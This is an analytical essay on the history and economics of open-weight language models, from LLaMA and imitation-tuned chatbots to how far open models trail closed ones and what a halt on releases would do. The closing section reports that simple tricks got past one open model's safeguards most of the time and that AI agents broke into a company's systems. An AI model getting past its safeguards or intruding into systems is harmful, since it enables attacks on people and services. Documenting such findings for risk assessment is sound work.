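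MosaicML later released Chat and Instruct versions of a 30-billion-parameter model, and again allowed commercial use only of the Instruct version. LMSYS tested both on MT-Bench, which has 80 questions with follow-ups and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers out of 10. The Chat version scored 6.39, the same as Vicuna-13B, and the Instruct version scored 5.22. MosaicML intended its first Instruct model for short requests, so avoiding OpenAI's outputs does not fully explain the difference. Still, given this difference, some of the gap that LMSYS noticed between chatbots based on LLaMA and those with permissive licences probably came from the tuning data and not from the base model.

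The alternative to imitation was to pay people for training data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) argues that no open base model, LLaMA included, could replace a product like ChatGPT, because its owner had spent heavily on tuning it to human preferences. Meta did this work itself for Llama 2-Chat. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, according to the survey *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023), while Vicuna-33B, which was trained on copied conversations, had scored 7.12. These scores suggest that imitation was a cheap substitute for human labour in training models for ordinary conversation. They don't prove that Vicuna was better, because GPT-4 grades the benchmark and may favour answers that resemble OpenAI's.

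### ChatGPT and the demand for chatbots

The release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 is the obvious alternative to LLaMA as an explanation for what changed in early 2023. Wolfe, in *The History of Open-Source LLMs*, writes that language models did not surge in popularity until ChatGPT, because base models tend to produce repetitive and unhelpful text. If the demand ChatGPT created was enough by itself, developers should have started building well-known chatbots on GPT-J or Flan-T5 that December, without waiting for better weights.

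LLaMA appeared 86 days after ChatGPT, and no open chatbot released in between became nearly as well known as Alpaca, which came out 17 days after LLaMA. This is only moderate evidence, because 86 days is a short time to collect data and train a model, and the paper on Self-Instruct, the method behind Alpaca's data, wasn't published until December 2022.

The builders' choice of base model is stronger evidence. Of the 26 downloadable models in the LMSYS table of June 2023, 15 were LLaMA or derived from it, including the six with the highest MT-Bench scores. Demand for chatbots should have helped every open model, and companies had good reason to prefer one they could sell. The sample may favor LLaMA, though, because LMSYS chose which models to test and had itself built Vicuna on LLaMA.

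Stable Diffusion is the clearest evidence that strong open weights can set off a burst of building without ChatGPT. ChatGPT also can't have prompted Meta to develop LLaMA. Meta said development took about five months, so it must have begun around September 2022, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT does explain why people mostly built chatbots, and probably why so many people cared. It also produced the conversations that Vicuna was trained on.

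### The price cut of March 2023

On 1 March, five days after LLaMA's release, OpenAI began selling API access to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* gives the price as 0.2 cents per 1,000 tokens, a tenth of what its earlier GPT-3.5 models cost. OpenAI had cut ChatGPT's running costs by 90% since December. It also announced that it had dropped its pre-launch review of products and would no longer train on customers' data unless they agreed.

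Cheaper access to rented models should lead to more products built on them, and the early customers that OpenAI names are consistent with this. Snapchat added a chatbot, the study service Quizlet added a tutor, and the software company Shopify added an assistant to its shopping app.

The same price cut made downloaded models less attractive. At the new price, the average GPT-3 application of early 2021 would have cost $40 a day, while a machine running BLOOM cost $240. Products that had been just large enough to justify their own hardware no longer were. The price cut therefore cannot explain why people ran LLaMA at home. OpenAI's unreliable service may have been a reason for some of them. The company admitted that its uptime had been below expectations for two months.

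A lower price could still have helped people who wanted OpenAI's answers as training data. But Stanford paid the old price for Alpaca's 52,000 examples, and it came to less than $500. Vicuna's conversations cost nothing. Nomic's first GPT4All is a better case for the price cut, because it used answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. If its roughly 438,000 examples were about as long as Alpaca's, they would have cost up to

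438,000 / 52,000 × $500 ≈ $4,200

at the old price and $420 at the new one. A start-up could have paid either sum, but few hobbyists would have paid the first.

### Better data and cheaper tools

Tuning data had a large effect on a single base model's MT-Bench scores. LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 without tuning, 4.53 after tuning on Alpaca's data and 6.39 after tuning on the conversations used for Vicuna.

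If the data were the main cause of the burst, the same kind of tuning should have turned older models into good chatbots. FastChat-T5 comes close to a test of this. LMSYS made it from a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which anyone could download from October 2022. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) rates FastChat-T5 at 941 and Alpaca-13B at 937, based on users' votes. The two also had almost the same MMLU score, though Flan-T5's exam-like tuning probably inflated FastChat-T5's.

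A chatbot about as popular as Alpaca was therefore possible without LLaMA, but one as good as Vicuna probably was not. In June FastChat-T5 scored 3.04 on MT-Bench, less than half of Vicuna's score, and its rating had fallen below Alpaca's. Its small size may partly explain these results, but the experiments with fixed tuning data show that better data cannot account for all of the improvement in chatbots in early 2023.

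Methods for fine-tuning and storing models with less memory are less likely to be the main cause, because LoRA and one-byte storage both came before LLaMA. At half a byte per weight, GPT-J would have needed only about 3 GB, so a wave of laptop chatbots could have started with it. Instead, Gerganov wrote llama.cpp for LLaMA, and others then adapted such software for older models, as TurboPilot did for CodeGen. The order was similar with images, where hobbyists adapted LoRA to Stable Diffusion about four months after that model's release. Good weights seem to have drawn programmers to the tools more than the reverse, and the tools then let many more people take part.

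LLaMA was therefore probably necessary for the best chatbots of spring 2023 and for most of the experiments on home computers. ChatGPT probably drew much of the audience, and the training data it provided is a large part of why the chatbots seemed so good in conversation.

### The substitutes for LLaMA

Other developers had released several comparable base models by the end of June 2023. Touvron and colleagues compared the MPT and Falcon models with LLaMA, using the best score for MPT and Falcon from either Meta's tests or published results. The MMLU scores below come from that comparison. LLaMA-7B scored 35.1%, LLaMA-13B 46.9% and LLaMA-33B 57.8%.

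| Model | Weights public | Quality | Relation to LLaMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | By April 2023 | Slightly below GPT-NeoX-20B | Followed DeepMind's rule instead |
| MPT-7B | 5 May | 26.8% on MMLU; level with LLaMA-7B in MosaicML's tests | Same number of training tokens; used part of a copy of LLaMA's data |
| Falcon-40B | 25 May | 55.4% on MMLU | Training began in December 2022 |
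| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 6 June (preview on 5 May) | Four points below LLaMA-7B on HELM | Copied LLaMA's data; computing grant from autumn 2022 |
| MPT-30B | 22 June | 46.9% on MMLU | MosaicML was already training a 30-billion-parameter model in September 2022 |

Cerebras, a chip company, trained models on the Pile, the best-known public dataset, and followed DeepMind's rule, the best public advice on training (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023, *Cerebras-GPT*). It therefore stopped after 257 billion tokens, about a quarter of what LLaMA-13B was trained on. Its largest model averaged 57.0% on seven standard tests, compared with 58.4% for GPT-NeoX-20B. The training was efficient, using well under half as much compute as GPT-NeoX-20B, but the model was no better than what builders could download a year earlier. Dey and colleagues believed that LLaMA-13B was better but could not get access to test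 it.

The RedPajama project, led by Together, set out to make an open copy of LLaMA. On 17 April, 52 days after LLaMA's announcement, it published a dataset built from the description in Meta's paper. Its 3-billion-parameter model used the same design as EleutherAI's Pythia, to find out what the new data added. Together's *Releasing 3B and 7B RedPajama-INCITE family of models* (2023) reports an average HELM score of 40.6% for this model and 37.7% for the similar-sized Pythia. The RedPajama model also trained on more than twice as many tokens, so both the amount and the choice of text may have helped.

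Together's *RedPajama 7B now available* (2023) attributes part of the larger model's four-point deficit to hardware. The project trained on 3,072 older processors in a US government supercomputer. These processors supported only the narrow number format that BigScience had abandoned when it trained BLOOM.

MosaicML had the method before LLaMA. In September 2022 Venigalla and Li, in *Mosaic LLMs*, put GPT-3's size and token count into DeepMind's formula and got a predicted loss of 2.078. A model with 30 billion parameters and 610 billion tokens came out at 2.071, slightly better, for

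6 × 30 billion × 610 billion ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 operations

or about 35% of GPT-3's compute. They priced this at $450,000 and were already training such a model. MPT-7B, the first base model in the MPT series, took 9.5 days on 440 processors and cost about $200,000. MosaicML found that it and LLaMA-7B each came top on six of 12 tests. Meta's comparison was less kind, with MPT-7B close to guessing on MMLU and five points behind on general knowledge.

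Falcon, from the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, drew the least on LLaMA. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that the team began writing the software in August 2022 and training in December. They based the design on Google's PaLM and filtered most of the training text from the web themselves. Falcon-40B came close to LLaMA-33B on MMLU but was well behind it in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* gives Falcon 91 and a LLaMA model 102 on an index that combines many tests.

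A long training run did not guarantee a good model. MosaicML lists 800 billion training tokens for Stability AI's StableLM, but the tuned 7-billion-parameter version scored 24.4% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

### How long the delay would have been

If Meta had published its paper but kept the weights private, with no leak, RedPajama and MPT-7B would still have had a recipe to follow. Builders would have waited about ten weeks for a rough equivalent of LLaMA-7B. To reach LLaMA-13B's score on MMLU, they would have waited three months for Falcon-40B or four for MPT-30B.

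Without the paper, the wait would have been longer. Falcon's developers took about seven and a half months to get from their first software to announcing a finished model, and nearly ten to release the weights. A capable group that started from scratch just after ChatGPT and worked at that speed would have announced a model in mid-July 2023 and released the weights in late September, five and seven months after LLaMA.

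Without LLaMA, Falcon might still have arrived on time, but the Technology Innovation Institute might have kept it closed or opened it later. When the institute announced Falcon on 15 March 2023, it called the model proprietary (Technology Innovation Institute, 2023). It released the weights ten weeks later and dropped its royalties on commercial use on 31 May. By then the response to LLaMA had shown how much outsiders wanted such models. Willison (2023), in *17th April 2023*, took the number of projects based on LLaMA, despite its licence, as clear evidence of demand for a fully open alternative.

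A reasonable estimate of the delay is therefore three to nine months, most likely about six. It would have been about three months if Falcon had still been released openly on the same date, and closer to nine if work had started late or a first attempt had failed, as StableLM did. A delay of several years is unlikely, because the knowledge was public, a training run cost a few hundred thousand dollars and several groups were already at work. Almazrouei and colleagues estimate that open models were about 18 months behind closed ones in training compute and that the gap was not widening, so LLaMA was not far ahead of its time.

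The delay would have differed between users. At half a byte per weight, MPT-30B takes 15 GB and Falcon-40B 20 GB, so people with ordinary laptops would probably have waited until near the end of the range for something as good as LLaMA-13B. People who only wanted casual conversation would hardly have waited, because neither FastChat-T5 nor the version of Open Assistant built on Pythia needed LLaMA.

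## How far the period predicts the effects of a future halt in open-weight releases

If Meta had kept LLaMA private, builders would probably have waited about six months for a substitute, because other developers were already training them. A general halt, in which every developer kept the weights of its new models private from now on, would remove those substitutes too. The years before LLaMA would be a good guide to its effects if four conditions held again: trailing actors had only weak weights to build on, few organisations could train better ones, a stronger model's answers could not make up the difference, and renting was a poor replacement. As of December 2026, all four conditions have changed, not always in builders' favour.

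### Existing weights would remain

In spring 2021 the best general-purpose language model that anyone could download was GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters. In December 2026 it is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and its scores are close to those of the best closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers cannot withdraw a model once its weights are out. After a halt, outsiders could therefore keep building on K3.1 Pro and other released models, but they would get no newer ones.

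Few people could run that frozen base themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, they take up

3 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.5 TB

or at least 19 processors with 80 GB of memory. That is more than four times what BLOOM needed at two bytes per parameter. Hosting companies could go on renting the model out, but hobbyists would be stuck with something weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. For home users, a halt would therefore freeze the base up to a year behind the frontier.

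### How far open weights trail today

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months on average, or about 7 points on this index. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

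The four-month figure uses a lenient standard. Epoch AI resamples the benchmark scores and recalculates the index for each sample. It counts an open model as level with an earlier closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the gap grows to six months. Epoch AI also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers optimise harder for public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. For both reasons, the true gap is probably larger.

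Tests of particular skills mostly give longer lags. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks against whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch AI index for hacking. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

The newest general figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and looked up when a publicly available closed model first reached that score.

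| Date | Test | Open model | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| October 2026 | Hacking index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| 3 December 2026 | General index, best US open model (Raschka) | Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

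The GLM models come from Z.ai, the Chinese company formerly called Zhipu AI, which helped make GLM-130B. Open models seem to be catching up on hacking, since AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Raschka's figures also show what a freeze does. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Nobody released a better open model in the next 29 days, so the lag grew by 29 days, to 93. In a year-long halt it would reach

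93 + 365 = 458 days

or about 15 months, if nobody improved the model. For hacking, the lag would be about a year and a half. These sums do not depend on how fast closed models improve, but the practical importance of being 15 months behind does.

### A frozen base after one year

Epoch AI's index can give a rough idea of the size of that gap. If 8 points equal four months, the frontier gains 2 points a month. A base that started 8 points behind would after a year trail by

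8 + 12 × 2 = 32 points

This simple version mixes two standards, because the 8 points are a difference between central estimates and the four months come from the lenient rule. The stricter six months is the better match. The pace of progress can also be measured directly from the index. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Progress has been faster lately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Small revisions to the index may account for part of that rise.

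| Basis for the frontier's pace | Points per month | Gap after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 points in four months | 2.0 | 32 |
| 8 points in six months | 1.3 | 24 |
| Trend since September 2024 | 1.2 | 22 |
| June to November 2026 | 2.3 | 36 |

GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 126 on this index, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162. On the slowest assumption, a year's halt would therefore leave the frozen base about as far behind the frontier as GPT-4 is behind GPT-5. On the fastest, it would be about as far behind as GPT-4 is behind GPT-5.5 Pro.

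The index also gives an estimate of the gap before LLaMA. Cerebras-GPT-13B, which was slightly worse than GPT-NeoX-20B, scores 82, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113 in June 2023. The gap is 31 points, although the 90% interval for the Cerebras model's score runs from 68 to 91. At the rates in the table, a frozen base would fall 31 points behind in 10 to 20 months.

After a halt, users of existing open-weight models would still be better off than the builders of 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B could hardly answer an exam question, while a Kimi or GLM model would keep all its present abilities without further updates. Cloutier and colleagues judged in August 2026 that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 could do much of the coding and agent work that people pay for.

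The starting gap of 8 points is an average for the spring. In July, Kimi K3 came within about five points of Claude Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 then raised the frontier by more than 11 points. The result also depends on the frontier advancing at the same pace, nobody leaking or releasing a new model, and outsiders gaining nothing from further training.

Recent experience contradicts the last assumption. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more post-training. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier when its weights came out in the summer, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, so the same base had gained on the frontier over about three months. Z.ai did something similar in August with GLM-5.3. It announced that the model uses GLM-5.2's base and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

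However, Moonshot and Z.ai did this work on their own models, with far more computing power than a typical outsider has. A halt would presumably stop them from publishing such improved versions too. Outsiders would then have to repeat the training themselves, while closed developers applied the same methods to better base models. A well-funded company could probably keep the gap below the figures in the table for a while, but a hobbyist probably could not.

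### Who could train a replacement

Many more organisations can get close to the frontier within a year now than in GPT-3's time. Rethink Priorities' case studies covered nine models of GPT-3's class from the two years or so after its release. By early August 2026, a year after GPT-5's release, at least ten developers had a model that scored as high as GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and the American start-up Thinking Machines. The two counts are not strictly comparable, since the first is of models and the second is of developers.

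The price of entry has risen all the same. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, or about 18 times as many as GPT-3. At the price per operation implied by Rethink Priorities' estimate for OPT-175B, that would cost

$1.7 million × 18.4 ≈ $31 million

Newer processors are cheaper per operation, so Moonshot probably paid less for this run. But trials and failed runs add to the cost. For OPT, they raised the total computing cost to about three and a half times that of the final run.

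Volunteers have fallen furthest behind. At the speed EleutherAI reached with its 96 donated processors, training Kimi K2.5 would take about 16 years. On Epoch AI's index, INTELLECT-1, which the start-ups Prime Intellect and Arcee AI made with Hugging Face in November 2024, scored only as high as LLaMA-13B, which Meta had announced 21 months earlier.

The number of capable companies affects how long a halt could last. Meta alone changed what language-model builders could do by releasing weights in 2023, and one sponsor did the same for images in 2022. With ten or more developers near the frontier, a halt would hold only if all of them had a reason to keep their weights private. Either a law or financial interest could give them that reason, though a law would have to bind companies in both China and the United States. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the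 long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

Some companies have already withheld the weights of important models. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. But Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December 2026, which made it the strongest open model from the United States. Individual companies are changing their policies in both directions, and no general halt is under way.

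### Learning from closed models

Today's closed models can provide step-by-step reasoning, and training a weaker model on it helps much more than training on the chat answers that builders copied in early 2023. Outsiders could therefore gain more from a closed model's outputs during a halt than they could from GPT-3's.

Owners now try much harder to prevent distillation, the copying of a model by collecting its answers. OpenAI's terms already banned it in 2023, but a contract does not stop anyone from collecting answers. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Moonshot's release, reports that Anthropic has strengthened its technical defences against distillation. OpenAI has published its first report on its own countermeasures, and three US security agencies have also acted.

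Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has contributed to open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggest Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its own design work, and 佘 treats K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the distillation theory because it improved after defences against distillation had tightened. That improvement is some evidence against the theory but not conclusive, since Moonshot could have used data from before the change, and the defences do not block every request. If distillation does matter, stricter enforcement during a halt would widen the gap further.

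Open models can now be used to train other models too. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use, so a university could train a small model on GLM-5.2's reasoning without asking permission. In 2022 no downloadable model was good enough to make this worthwhile. After a halt, the existing open models would become less useful for this over time, because they would lack what closed models learned later. Companies with closed models also have data that their models' answers do not reveal. Interconnects expects these companies to pull ahead in one area by training directly on feedback from their users.

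### What renting offers now

In late 2022, renting GPT-3 was usually cheaper than running a downloaded model. Judging by a comparison in Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the largest GPT-3 cost $20 per million output tokens then, the same as Anthropic's much more capable Claude Opus 5.5 costs now. Moonshot charges $10 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, as does OpenAI for GPT-6.1 Sol.

The price per token doesn't reflect how much more text current models read and write on a long task. AISI compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so customers of other hosts may pay different amounts. Open models are now the cheaper option for a company that runs thousands of such tasks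 a day. After a halt, the company would keep that saving on tasks that existing open models can do, but it would have to pay the closed companies' prices for tasks those models can't do.

Those further tasks are also worth much more than they were. A copywriter in 2021 who had to use GPT-J instead of GPT-3 got worse drafts. A company limited in 2027 or 2028 to open models released before a halt might be unable to automate work that its competitors had given to closed models. Interconnects describes open models as always catching up, because the best closed ones keep making more valuable tasks possible.

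Customers would have more suppliers to choose from than AI Dungeon's developer had when it depended on OpenAI. Interconnects counts four substantive providers of closed models, and developers that stopped releasing weights would presumably sell access instead. Having more suppliers would help a customer whose supplier raised its prices or discontinued a model. As in 2021, it would do little for people whose work every supplier forbids, people who cannot send private text to a supplier, or people who need to examine a model's internals.

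### Arguments from the early years

OpenAI argued in 2020 that an owner can cut off harmful uses of a rented model but not of a published one. The cases of Project December and GPT-4chan support this. The strongest counterargument is that the known harms from weak open models were mostly minor, and that sellers of later WormGPT versions were able to use a rented model for their purposes anyway.

Outside developers' cheap improvements to language models depended on Meta's base model, and after a halt in open-weight releases they would have to keep building on an ageing one. This weakens the case that restrictions would achieve little, which follows from the prediction in a leaked 2023 Google memo that outsiders would erode the big companies' advantage.

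EleutherAI defended releasing GPT-NeoX-20B by arguing that it would help safety researchers more than leading companies. This argument still has some force, since AISI says that some of its safety work requires open weights. But EleutherAI based the argument on the circumstances of the time, and a model three months behind the frontier can now do things that neither GPT-3 nor GPT-NeoX-20B could.

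Most of the public dispute in 2026 is about such abilities, especially hacking, rather than the lessons of 2020 to 2023. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by Anthropic researchers, makes the case for caution. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks without help. In simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same tricks failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic sells closed models, so it gains from this comparison, but an independent test also shows how capable GLM-5.3 is. Epoch AI used the model to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working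 attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 for each of six versions.

Defenders of open weights reply that the same models protect people. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Fasano and colleagues themselves acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Even a prominent supporter of open models, Nathan Lambert, reopened the question after a wave of serious vulnerabilities in October, in Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*

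The early record cannot settle this dispute. It contains a racist bot and some fraudulent emails because that was about all the harm GPT-J could do, so it is weak evidence about models that can break into a browser. A halt now would also not undo the releases that worry Anthropic, since GLM-5.3 would stay in circulation. It could give defenders more time with each later generation of closed models before attackers could download an equivalent. By AISI's measurements, that head start is four to seven months.
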